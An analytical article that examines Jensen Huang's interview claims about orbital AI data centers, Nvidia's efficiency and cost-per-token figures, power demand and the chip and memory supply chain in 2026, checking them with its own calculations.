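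The main attraction of orbit is solar power. Huang said that satellites in polar orbits can have sunlight 24 hours a day. In some of these orbits, a satellite follows the line between day and night and almost never enters Earth's shadow, so it doesn't need heavy batteries to run in the dark. A solar panel in such an orbit can be up to eight times as productive as one on Earth, according to *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025). Travis Beals leads Project Suncatcher, Google's research on AI data centers in space.

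A rough calculation supports the upper end of his range. A square meter in constant sunlight above the atmosphere receives about 33 kilowatt-hours a day, while one on the ground in a place with average sunshine receives about four. Compared with a desert, orbit's advantage is closer to five times. Orbital data centers also need no land or grid connection, which matters more as local opposition to new data centers grows.

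Huang was more interested in a smaller job, processing satellite images. He expects satellites to photograph the whole Earth continuously in very fine detail and produce "petabytes and petabytes of data". Sending one petabyte, or a million gigabytes, to the ground over a radio link of one gigabit a second would take 93 days. A computer on the satellite could compare each picture with the previous one and send only what has changed.

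This case is easier to make because the data is already in space and a few chips may be enough. It gets weaker as communications improve, since a 100-gigabit-per-second laser link could send the same petabyte in about 22 hours. But there would still be little reason to send most of those pictures, because they would show nothing new.

### The cost of getting there

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*, cites an estimate by the investment firm ARK Invest that SpaceX's launch costs have fallen 95% since 2008, to about $1,000 a kilogram. SpaceX gives the AI1's power as 70 kilowatts per ton, so if that refers to the peak, each satellite weighs 2.14 tons. For a gigawatt of average computing power:

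- 1 gigawatt ÷ 120 kilowatts = about 8,300 satellites
- 8,300 × 2.14 tons = about 18,000 tons
- 18,000 tons at $1,000 a kilogram = $18 billion

On the ground, five years of electricity for a gigawatt data center would cost $3.5 billion at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. At today's launch costs, launching the satellites would cost about five times as much as that electricity, not counting the satellites themselves. A fair comparison would also include the cost of the ground data center's building, cooling and grid connection.

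Google's researchers think launch prices could fall below $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s, according to TechRepublic's *Google’s ‘Project Suncatcher’ Aims to Power AI Data Centers from Space*. At $200 a kilogram, the launches would cost $3.6 billion, almost the same as the electricity, which is why Google expects the two options to become comparable around that price.

People in the industry disagree about how soon running AI in space will become cheaper than on the ground. Musk said in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two years, or "three at the latest". Beals didn't expect it to be cheaper in the next five years, he told NPR (2026) in *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*. Beals's estimate is more convincing, because Musk's depends on Starship, SpaceX's new fully reusable rocket, cutting launch costs to about a fifth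 of their present level much sooner than Google expects.

### Radiation and repair

High-energy particles in space can change a stored number or permanently damage a chip. Google fired a beam of protons at its TPUs, and they still worked after almost three times the dose it expects in a five-year mission, which is encouraging about permanent damage. But a single changed number can spoil a calculation without damaging the chip, so the software has to detect such errors and repeat the work.

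Repairs may be a harder problem. At the interruption rate Meta reported from training Llama 3, a 72-GPU system would be interrupted about 60 times in five years. Many of these interruptions would need only a restart, but others could require replacing a failed part, which a technician can do on the ground. Brandon Lucia, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that being in orbit multiplies the cost and complexity of such problems by 10 or perhaps 100.

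Huang's answer was to design systems that tolerate failures. He said Nvidia's engineers were studying radiation, redundancy and continuous testing for defects so that "the computer never breaks, it just gets slower". If four of 72 GPUs failed, for example, software could move their work to the other 68, though the owner would still have paid to build and launch all 72.

Orbit also suits inference better than training large models. Training a model across many satellites would require them to exchange results constantly over laser links, which are much slower than the NVLink cables inside a rack. For inference, one satellite with 72 GPUs could hold and run a complete model by itself.

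Fridman asked Huang whether computing in space was five, ten or twenty years away. Huang didn't give a date. He called himself "so much more practical" and said he was "cultivating space" while he looked for nearer opportunities. His favorite answer was to "eliminate waste" first, meaning the power grid's idle capacity. This is the right order on cost, because power already available on the ground can be used without launching hardware into orbit.

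### Orbital projects by December 2026

Huang told Fridman that "NVIDIA GPUs are the first GPUs in space". This is doubtful if taken literally, because astronauts have used laptops with ordinary graphics chips for decades. The claim is more plausible if he meant powerful AI chips. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100, a data center GPU, and ran one of Google's AI models on it.

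Starcloud raised another $250 million in August 2026 from investors including Nvidia. Jewett (2026), in *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*, reports that the company's valuation had more than doubled in five months. Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, thinks the hard part will be booking launches after SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028. Starcloud may then depend on Starship, which SpaceX will also need for its own AI satellites.

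Google launched its first Suncatcher satellite on 1 October, on a SpaceX rocket. It is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs. Nine days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that it was operating as expected. The chips can run for only 15 minutes at a time before they have to cool off, so they evidently produce heat faster than the satellite can radiate it. Beals told NPR that the radiators were among the satellite's heaviest components. He also called the mission "a very minimal test", so the 15-minute limit doesn't apply to orbital computing in general. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the connection between them.

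SpaceX has the largest plans but had not launched an AI1 by early December. On 25 November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorized it to launch up to a million AI satellites. The Rundown AI's *FCC clears up to 1 million SpaceX AI satellites amid crowding concerns* (2026) notes that the approval is conditional and has raised concerns about collisions, debris and interference with astronomy. At 120 kilowatts each, a million satellites would supply 120 gigawatts of computing.

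According to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026), the license requires SpaceX to deploy all the satellites by 2040. If deployment starts in 2028, SpaceX would have to launch around 80,000 a year, or more than 200 a day. SpaceX took nearly seven years to put 10,000 Starlink internet satellites into orbit. The authorization is therefore poor evidence that SpaceX will deploy a million AI satellites.

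SpaceX's dates for the first launches also vary. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in September that it aimed to launch the first satellites in 2027. According to the Starmind page, SpaceX's factory will produce thousands of them "as soon as late 2027", while according to a document for investors, deployment will start in 2028 at the earliest. These dates would be consistent if SpaceX launches a few test satellites in 2027 and begins regular deployment in 2028. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, applied in March to launch a network of 51,600 satellites.

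After the interview, on 1 December, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a version of Vera Rubin that it designed with SpaceX for use in orbit. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reports that the system will go into SpaceX's satellites and possibly other companies' spacecraft. *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives 2027 as the planned launch date. Kyber Galaxy has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the same as the Vera Rubin rack on the ground, and half as many GPUs as the delayed Kyber rack.

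GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) reports that Nvidia is aiming for a third of the ground rack's mass and volume. Nvidia needs a lighter rack because the ground version weighs about 1.8 metric tons, which would leave little of the AI1 satellite's 2.14 tons for SpaceX's solar panels and radiators. A rack a third as heavy would weigh about 0.6 tons.

Power is also limited. If 72 GPUs and their supporting chips draw 200 kilowatts on the ground, they would need more than the AI1's 150-kilowatt peak, so Nvidia would have to run them more slowly or SpaceX would have to build a larger satellite.

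Nvidia has a commercial reason to solve these problems even if Huang prefers to use spare power on Earth first. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and says its satellites can use computers from any supplier. It also plans to make its own AI chips with Tesla, Musk's car company. If Nvidia waited until orbital computing was clearly profitable, SpaceX might already be using its own chips instead.

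## The claim of a millionfold gain in ten years

Better cooling can free perhaps a tenth of a site's power for more computers. Huang expected much larger gains from generating more tokens with each watt. When Fridman asked what might stop AI's growth, Huang named power first and then made three claims, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript:

- Moore's law would have improved computing about 100 times in ten years, and Nvidia improved it a million times.
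- Co-design improves tokens per second per watt by "orders of magnitude every single year".
- Nvidia's computers cost more than they used to, but the cost of a token falls by an order of magnitude, or tenfold, every year.

### Three rates that don't match

Gains compound, so the tenth root of a ten-year gain gives the yearly rate:

| Claim | Gain each year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, doubling every two years | 1.4 times | 32 times |
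| Moore's law, as Huang described it | 1.6 times | 100 times |
| Nvidia's improvement in computing | 4 times | 1 million times |
| Fall in the cost of a token | 10 times | 10 billion times |

Huang's figure for Moore's law amounts to a doubling every 18 months. That version comes from David House, an Intel executive who predicted how fast computer performance would improve, while Moore counted only the components on a chip.

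The last two rows differ by a factor of 10,000. "Orders of magnitude" every year would be an even larger gain, at least a hundredfold a year, so Huang can't have meant it literally.

The cost of a token depends on the model as well as the machine, so it could fall faster than computing improves. But Huang has also counted better models toward the millionfold gain. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia predicts AI models one million times more powerful than ChatGPT*, he said on an earnings call in early 2023 that new processors, systems, algorithms and models had made language-model processing a million times faster. If that figure is right, costs can have fallen tenfold a year only in recent years.

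### What Moore's law would have given

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Dennard scaling, which kept these denser chips from overheating, follows from the power a transistor uses as it switches, which is roughly:

power = C × V² × f

*C* is the transistor's capacitance, which determines how much charge each switch moves, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the number of switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size and lower the voltage by the same factor. The capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the transistor can switch 1.43 times as fast. The transistor's power falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49 of the old level, and so does its area. Twice as many transistors then fit on the chip and run 43% faster, but the chip gets no hotter.

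This stopped working in the mid-2000s, because at lower voltages transistors leak too much current when they are off. Moore's law continued more slowly. Nvidia's P100, its main AI chip in 2016, had 15.3 billion transistors, and Rubin has 336 billion, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*. That is 22 times as many in ten years, and Nvidia needed two large pieces of silicon per GPU to fit them.

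Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in a talk at the National University of Singapore that better manufacturing had improved performance per watt only threefold in 12 years (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026)). So Huang's hundredfold figure is a generous estimate of the gain from Moore's law, at least for Nvidia's own chips.

### What the million has meant

Huang was already claiming a millionfold speedup in March 2022, when he attributed it to accelerated computing "at data center scale and combined with machine learning", according to BigDATAwire's *Nvidia CEO Touts a 'Million X' Speedup in AI* (2022). The same number could still be right four years later, because steady growth of fourfold a year gives a gain of about a millionfold over any ten years.

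Huang has been less consistent about what the figure measures. PC Gamer's *Jen-Hsun reckons Nvidia has driven the 'cost of computing down'* reports a version in which the cost of computing fell a million times over 20 years, which is only a halving every year. Tom's Hardware's *'In the last 10 years, AI has advanced 1 million times'* pointed out that when Huang made that claim in London in June 2025, he didn't explain whether he meant hardware or software. According to The AI Corner's *NVIDIA's CEO handed Stanford students the playbook for the next 10 years*, he put the gain "somewhere between 100,000x and 1,000,000x" in a 2026 lecture at Stanford and said that with numbers so big it doesn't really matter.

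Nvidia's own machines offer a way to check that range. In April 2016 it introduced the DGX-1, a computer with eight P100 GPUs and a peak speed of 170 teraflops, or 170 trillion operations a second. The Vera Rubin pod's peak is 60 exaflops, about 350,000 times as high. Nearly all of the increase comes from three sources:

| Source of the gain | From | To | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| More GPUs | 8 | 1,152 | 144 |
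| Faster GPUs, using 16-bit numbers | 21 teraflops | 4,000 teraflops | 188 |
| Using 4-bit numbers instead | 4,000 teraflops | 50,000 teraflops | 12.5 |

The first factor comes mostly from buying much more hardware. A DGX-1 drew up to 3.2 kilowatts, while the pod's 16 GPU racks would draw about 3.2 megawatts at 200 kilowatts each, a thousand times as much. Peak speed per watt therefore rose about 340 times, or only 27 times if both machines use 16-bit numbers.

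In its March 2026 keynote, NVIDIA advertised "40 million times more compute in just ten years". Forty million DGX-1s would match the peak speed of about 136,000 Rubin GPUs, so the figure seems to compare one computer with a large data center.

Peak speeds leave out software and better use of memory, which also affect how many tokens a machine generates. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chip uses 42,500 times less energy per token than the P100 did eight years earlier. That is an improvement of about 3.8 times a year, or about 600,000 times in ten years, which is close to Huang's million. But the P100 is a very weak baseline for this test. It had 16 gigabytes of memory, so a large modern model would have to be spread over hundreds of them, and they would spend most of their time and energy moving data.

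A millionfold is therefore a fair rough figure for how much more Nvidia's largest systems can do. As a measure of energy efficiency, it is likely to hold only when the old machine is running a model far too big for it.

### The older claim of a thousandfold per chip

For single chips, Nvidia has used an older baseline, the K20X GPU of 2012. Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) gives its speed as 3.94 trillion operations a second, compared with 4,000 trillion for the H100, the main AI chip of the Hopper generation. Dally divided the thousandfold gain into four factors, according to Merritt's *Heeding Huang’s Law*:

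- simpler number formats: 16 times
- more complex instructions: 12.5 times
- better manufacturing: 2.5 times
- sparsity, or skipping multiplications by zero: 2 times

Simpler number formats help so much because a chip multiplies two numbers by combining every bit of one with every bit of the other. Halving the bits in each number therefore cuts the work to about a quarter.

Part of the gain comes from instructions that do more arithmetic at once. Before a GPU can calculate, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. Dally put the energy for this at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with 1.5 for one multiplication and addition. Nvidia's newer instructions multiply small tables of numbers, so 128 operations share the same 30 picojoules. The arithmetic then takes 110 picojoules, which is most of the energy used.

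Sparsity is the weakest of the four. The doubling applies only if developers have set half the model's numbers to zero in a pattern the chip can skip, and many don't.

Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the comparison to Blackwell, which is 5,000 times as fast as the K20X. Blackwell draws about four times the power, so it is 1,250 times as efficient. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, including the gain from using numbers with fewer bits.

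Independent data on chips show a lower rate. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI hardware, found in 2024 that the leading chips became about 40% more energy-efficient each year. That compounds to a 29-fold gain over ten years, almost the same as the 27-fold gain from the DGX-1 to Vera Rubin with 16-bit numbers. Most of the difference between 27 and the much larger figures comes from changing how the chip does the calculation and what software it runs.

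### How many tokens a watt produces

Companies also run real models and count the tokens produced, because peak speed doesn't show how many tokens customers will get. CoreWeave published the first test of Vera Rubin in July 2026. The company ran DeepSeek-R1 on a Vera Rubin rack and on a GB200 rack, the first version of Grace Blackwell. At the same response speed, the Vera Rubin rack produced ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt. According to CoreWeave's specifications, that response speed was 150 tokens per second for each user, and the GB200 rack produced 80,000 tokens per second per megawatt.

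The GB200 rack generated 0.08 tokens per joule. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take 12,500 joules, enough to run a 10-watt LED bulb for 21 minutes. On Vera Rubin, the same answer would take only enough energy to run the bulb for about two minutes.

CoreWeave rents out these racks and Nvidia owns shares in it, so an outside check is useful. Two days later, writing for SemiAnalysis, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) reported results from engineering samples in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*. They also used DeepSeek-R1 but found a gain of 5.4 times per megawatt. They compared Vera Rubin with the GB200's performance in July 2026, and wrote that the gap was wider against its performance in 2025.

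The difference comes from software. Engineers had raised the GB200's output per megawatt more than fourfold in three months without changing the hardware, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles down on AI factories* (2026). Comparing the new machine with the old one running old software makes the new one look much better. Vera Rubin's software was also new in July, so its lead may grow again.

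Response speed can matter even more, because handling more requests at once uses less energy per token but slows each response. In the first round of the MLPerf Endpoints test, CoreWeave ran DeepSeek-R1 on 68 GPUs of a GB200 rack and served 16,384 requests at once. The system generated 441,740 tokens a second, or 27 for each request. If the whole rack draws about 120 kilowatts, that is 3.9 million tokens a second per megawatt, nearly 50 times the 80,000 that CoreWeave gives for a speed of 150 tokens a second per user. Both tests used the same model and the same kind of rack, though they probably differed in software and prompt length.

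This helps explain Nvidia's best-known result, a 50-fold gain in performance per watt between the H200, a Hopper GPU, and the GB300 rack, the second version of Grace Blackwell. Nvidia's technical description of the pod cites InferenceMax for the figure but doesn't give the model or response speed. InferenceMax is an open benchmark, run by SemiAnalysis, that tests several models at many response speeds. Huang told the GTC audience that he had promised a 35-fold gain, and that SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, accused him of "sandbagging", or promising too little.

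The advantage of a 72-GPU rack is greatest at moderately high speeds per user. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, the rack generated up to 4.4 times as many tokens per GPU as a smaller Blackwell server. It reached that peak at 125 tokens a second per user, where the connection between GPUs limits the speed. A Hopper server has slower connections and slower memory, so it can barely reach some speeds. Near those speeds its output is tiny, and the rack's output can be almost any multiple of it.

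MLPerf, a set of benchmarks with industry-agreed rules, shows a much smaller gain. In the April 2026 round, the GB200 generated a little over twice as many tokens per GPU as the H200 on Llama 3.1 405B, according to CoreWeave. The standard server test for this model requires only about six tokens a second per user, which suits Hopper chips like the H200 well. The model is also not a mixture of experts, so it gains less from fast connections between GPUs. Power per GPU, including its share of the other equipment, was about 1.7 kilowatts for the GB200 and 1.3 for the H200, so the GB200 generated roughly 1.5 times as many tokens per watt.

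MLPerf also confirms the importance of software. CoreWeave doubled its own DeepSeek-R1 result on GB300 hardware between the September 2025 and April 2026 rounds.

Huang's largest recent figure was for a one-gigawatt AI factory. He said its output would rise from 2 million to 700 million tokens a second in two years, a 350-fold gain. The 700 million figure is realistic for fast responses, since CoreWeave's Vera Rubin result would scale up to about 800 million. But the size of the gain depends on the 2 million figure, which is extremely low and makes sense only if the older machines had to respond at a speed they were not built for.

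In August, NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reported an even steeper gain over the GB300, a rack only about a year old. The test used DeepSeek V4 Pro and agent tasks designed by SemiAnalysis, which had not yet reviewed the results. The 30x figure is the gain at the best point on the curve. Customers who want fast agents may see gains of this size, but those who process documents overnight can expect far less.

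### From tokens per watt to cost per token

A more efficient machine doesn't reduce the cost of a token by the same factor if it also costs more. The two are related by:

fall in cost per token = gain in tokens per megawatt ÷ rise in cost per megawatt

In the InferenceMax comparison, Nvidia reports 50 times the output per watt at one thirty-fifth of the cost per token, so each megawatt of the newer system cost about 1.4 times as much as the older one. Huang was right that output has risen faster than price.

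Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, doubted that this would continue. He estimated in March that Rubin GPUs might cost close to five times as much per watt as Blackwell, because Nvidia tends to price its chips by what they can earn. A tenfold gain in output would then only halve the chip cost per token. Four months later, Ibarra and colleagues found a fivefold gain in performance per dollar, almost as large as the gain per megawatt. This finding is better evidence than a price forecast, and it suggests that the cost per megawatt had risen by less than a tenth.

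NVIDIA's claim of a tenfold fall in cost from GB200 to Vera Rubin assumes that equipment costs no more per megawatt than before. This assumption is compatible with Huang's remark about rising prices, since a rack that draws more power can cost more without raising the cost per megawatt.

The first GB200 racks shipped in 2024, about two years before Vera Rubin. A fivefold fall over two years works out to 2.2 times a year, and a tenfold fall to 3.2 times. Huang's rate of tenfold a year is possible in the comparisons that favor Nvidia most, such as GB300 against H200, but he presented it as the normal rate, and the evidence for that is weak.

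### Why AI gets cheaper faster than tokens do

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

Epoch AI kept the score the same and let everything else change, including the model, the number of tokens in each answer and the seller's profit margin. Hardware tests run the same model on different machines, so Epoch AI's similar-sounding result doesn't confirm Huang's tenfold rate.

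Suppose a model with 50 billion active parameters needs 4,000 tokens to answer a science question. A year later, a better-trained model with 10 billion active parameters gives an equally good answer in 2,000 tokens. That takes a tenth as many operations, without any new chips. If new hardware also halves the cost of each operation, the answer costs a twentieth as much.

If hardware and its software make tokens two or three times cheaper each year, better models and lower margins have to supply another factor of four to six to reach 13. AI developers deserve much of the credit for that additional factor. Customers' bills aren't necessarily falling, because many customers switch to a newer, more expensive model as soon as it can do more.

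### Does efficiency save electricity?

Total power use depends on how many tokens people use and how efficiently machines generate them. If machines become ten times as efficient and people use five times as many tokens, power use halves. If people use 30 times as many, it triples. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the second case in 1865, when more efficient steam engines had made steam power so much cheaper that Britain burned more coal.

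Data centers' electricity use has stayed nearly flat in some periods and risen quickly in others. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world's data centers did about 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only 6% more electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that U.S. data centers' consumption stayed near 60 billion kilowatt-hours a year from 2014 to 2016. By 2023 it had nearly tripled, to 176 billion, partly because companies were installing servers with GPUs.

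Demand for AI computation has clearly grown faster than efficiency. Dally said the computation needed to train a leading model grew 10 million times between 2012 and 2024. Dividing that by his 1,250-fold gain in efficiency implies that each training run uses about 8,000 times as much energy. In his slides, he describes efficiency as only partly offsetting demand. Hennessy's *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026) puts growth in demand at four times a year, about twice the rate for GPUs.

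Nvidia says customers can use a more efficient rack to generate more tokens or to do the same work with less power. But it favored the first option in a film shown during the March keynote, warning that when power is limited, every unused watt is lost revenue. An operator with a fixed supply of electricity and customers waiting will nearly always choose more tokens.

Huang doesn't expect efficiency gains to reduce computing's total energy use. He told Fridman, "We should also get more power," and he told Stanford students that computing would probably need a thousand times more energy than it uses now.

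## Suppliers, memory and the speed of construction

If demand for tokens keeps growing faster than efficiency, companies will have to build more machines. At 39:17 in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Fridman asked Huang how much the supply chain kept him up at night, naming ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. "All the time, and we're working on it all the time," Huang said. A few minutes later he said he could sleep because he had "checked it off", and that bottlenecks didn't worry him.

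### The chain from ASML to a finished rack

| Stage | Main companies | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML | No other company makes the most advanced kind |
| Processors | TSMC | A new factory takes two to three years to build |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | HBM and ordinary memory compete for the same factories |
| Packaging | TSMC, Amkor, SPIL | Special equipment, and circuit boards from a few suppliers |
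| Rack assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Any missing part, and electricity for testing |

ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon discs called *wafers*. Finer patterns require light with a shorter wavelength. ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, produced by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. The company sold 44 EUV machines in 2024. TSMC and the memory makers all want them, but ASML can't double its output quickly because it depends on its own specialized suppliers, such as the German company Zeiss for mirrors.

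TSMC uses these machines to build Nvidia's chips layer by layer over several months. *Packaging* then joins the finished chips into one component. In TSMC's method, called CoWoS, the two pieces of silicon in a Rubin GPU and eight stacks of HBM sit side by side on a thin layer of fine wiring. That assembly goes onto a *substrate*, a small circuit board that connects it to the rest of the computer. Mistakes at this stage are expensive because one bad joint can ruin the GPU and all eight stacks.

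Huang said that about 200 suppliers contribute to each Vera Rubin rack. In July, Nvidia counted more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries. The scarcest part limits how many racks Nvidia can build. If it has enough HBM for 7,000 racks and enough of everything else for 10,000, it can ship only 7,000 and has to store the leftover parts.

### What Huang asked of the memory makers

Huang said that about three years before the interview he persuaded the chief executives of several memory companies to invest in HBM, which barely any supercomputers used at the time. He also asked them to adapt low-power phone memory for data centers, and he recalled them responding, "Cell phone memory for supercomputers?" He said the memory makers had since had record years.

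Huang didn't explain to Fridman why he wanted phone memory, but his reasons were sound. Phone makers need memory that uses little energy, and so does anyone who runs thousands of processors on a limited supply of power. The 36 CPUs in a Vera Rubin rack have up to 54,000 gigabytes of this memory, the same amount as 4,500 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

The timing in Huang's account is a bit off. Nvidia had used HBM in its main data center GPUs since the P100 in 2016, and in 2021 it announced Grace, a CPU that uses the type of memory found in phones. By 2023 he was probably asking suppliers to make far more of products they already sold him. That was still a hard request, because memory makers have often built too many factories in good years and lost billions when prices collapsed, and 2023 was one of the bad years.

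Huang said Nvidia had done tens or hundreds of billions of dollars of business with TSMC over three decades, and "we don't have a contract". He thinks people are wrong to credit TSMC's success only to its technology. He also admires how it runs busy factories and delivers wafers on the promised date even though hundreds of customers keep changing their orders.

Huang probably meant only that Nvidia has no long-term agreement obliging TSMC to reserve a certain amount of capacity, since a purchase order is itself a contract. Without such an agreement, both companies have flexibility, but in a shortage Nvidia has to rely on TSMC's goodwill and on being one of its largest customers.

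### Two hundred pods a week

When Fridman listed the contents of a Vera Rubin pod, Huang said Nvidia would probably have to "crank out about 200 of these pods a week". At 1,152 GPUs per pod:

- 200 × 1,152 = about 230,000 GPUs a week
- 230,000 × 52 = about 12 million GPUs a year

Each GPU contains two large pieces of silicon, and a wafer has room for about 60 of them. If 50 of the 60 work, making 12 million GPUs a year takes 480,000 wafers, or 40,000 a month, without counting CPUs or network chips. The GPUs also need 96 million stacks of HBM, each with 12 memory chips, so the memory makers would have to supply about 1.15 billion chips for these GPUs alone.

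Nvidia's own prices show how far away this was. In August, its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* estimated that each generation of equipment at a planned campus in Ohio could include 1.5 million GPUs and bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, presumably including its share of the other equipment. At those prices, 12 million GPUs a year would bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.6 trillion.

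Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October, an annual rate of about $430 billion. Huang's figure would require roughly three or four times those sales. Vera Rubin's first $20 billion of sales would correspond to only 10 to 13 pods a week, though production was still building up. Huang's figure makes sense as a target for a later year.

### Why Nvidia tests whole racks before delivery

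Nvidia's older AI computers arrived as parts, and technicians assembled the supercomputer in the data center. Huang said this had become impossible because the 72-GPU rack is so dense. Manufacturers now build and test the complete rack before shipping it.

If each of the rack's 5,000 copper cables has a 99.99% chance of being good, the chance that all of them are good is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 61%, so nearly four racks in ten would have at least one bad cable. This is one reason NVIDIA's suppliers test the cables in advance. Faults are easier to fix at a factory, which has spare parts and people who know the product. A fault that appears at the customer's site can leave millions of dollars of GPUs idle while someone looks for it. Customers still have to test the racks after delivery because transport can loosen connections.

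The factory then needs enough electricity and liquid cooling to run the racks at full power. Huang told Fridman that if a customer wanted 50 gigawatts of supercomputers and it took a week to manufacture them, the supply chain would need a gigawatt each week. Taken literally, this doesn't work, because testing 50 gigawatts of machines at once would take 50 gigawatts. He probably meant that factories make 50 gigawatts of machines a year and run each one for a week. Then:

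power in use for testing = yearly output × testing time in years

That gives 50 × 1/52, or 0.96 gigawatts, close to his answer. Shortening the test to three days would lower the figure to about 0.4 gigawatts. Running the racks at less than full power would also lower it.

Fifty gigawatts a year also looks high compared with Nvidia's sales. Nvidia earns about $25 billion for each gigawatt of Grace Blackwell and $40 billion for each gigawatt of Vera Rubin, according to SiliconANGLE. If all of Nvidia's other data center sales in the October quarter were Grace Blackwell, it sold about 4 gigawatts of equipment in three months, or 16 a year. A one-week test at that rate would draw about 0.3 gigawatts. That is still as much as a large data center uses, so Huang was right that suppliers had to plan for it.

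Testing time also ties up money. At 50 gigawatts a year and Vera Rubin prices, one extra week of testing would delay about $38 billion of sales.

### Memory and packaging in 2026

Memory became scarce and expensive in 2026. The market research firm TrendForce estimated in February that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by 90% to 95% in the first quarter. AI caused much of this. Micron has said that the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory for the same number of bits, so switching a factory line to HBM takes a lot of ordinary memory off the market. SK Hynix said in late 2025 that customers had already claimed all its memory production for 2026, and Micron decided to stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand.

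Nvidia got what it needed. Its revenue in the October quarter roughly doubled from a year earlier, and its gross margin barely changed. But its finance department reported that high memory prices had reduced sales of consumer PCs, which hurt Nvidia's graphics business. Shilov reports that rising costs also led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the fiscal year that starts in early 2027, so its customers may pay part of the cost of the shortage.

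Packaging shortages take longer to fix. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it was working with the packaging companies Amkor and SPIL to expand capacity beyond TSMC's. It also signed an agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese company, which will increase the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, but Kinsus is aiming to have the additional capacity in the third quarter of 2028. A shortage of substrates in 2026 would therefore last well over a year, however much Nvidia was willing to pay.

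Huang's confidence turned out to be justified for Nvidia, which was first in line and could therefore trust its suppliers' promises more than other buyers could. The bottlenecks were real, though, and those buyers suffered from them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia's purchasing has effectively denied its rivals enough capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers.

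### How much Nvidia has promised to buy

Huang told Fridman that he believed his suppliers, but Nvidia has also promised them money. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July. Nvidia confirmed the July figure in its August commentary and attributed it mainly to memory. 정 (2026) reports in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* that most of the money is for long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

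The commitments reached $390 billion by November, according to Shilov and to Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Kerravala reports that Kress said the supply agreements run through the end of the decade. Most of these commitments came after the interview, so personal trust was evidently not enough for suppliers who had to pay for new factories.

The larger totals in the press include other things. The $530 billion in the Tom's Hardware headline matches the sum of three totals in the August document:

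- $366 billion of commitments, including the $279 billion for supplies
- $56 billion for agreements with AI cloud companies and for data center leases that Nvidia expects to pass on to others
- $108.5 billion of guarantees, which Nvidia would have to pay only if its partners failed to

According to SemiAnalysis, cited in the same article, supply commitments rose by nearly $250 billion in one quarter. Nvidia's own figures show a rise of $160 billion.

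The schedule suggests that Nvidia was counting on substantial growth. Of the $279 billion, $92 billion was due in the six months to January 2027, $87 billion in the next fiscal year, $88 billion in the year after that, and the remaining $12 billion in later years. Nvidia's cost of revenue in the quarter to July was $24 billion, an annual rate of $96 billion. It had therefore committed to spend nearly as much each year, mainly on memory, as it was then spending on everything that goes into its products. That would be excessive if sales stayed flat and memory prices fell, but it is reasonable if Nvidia achieves the roughly 75% growth it forecasts for the next fiscal year.

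### Who loses if demand falls

Nvidia would bear the first loss. It has told investors in its annual reports that it places some orders it can't cancel and pays deposits to secure supplies. The memory makers might agree to delay deliveries, since they want Nvidia's future business, but they would have little reason to forgive the debt. Nvidia could also resell some of the memory, but it would be selling when prices were low. Ordinary and phone-type chips have many other buyers, while HBM has few outside AI.

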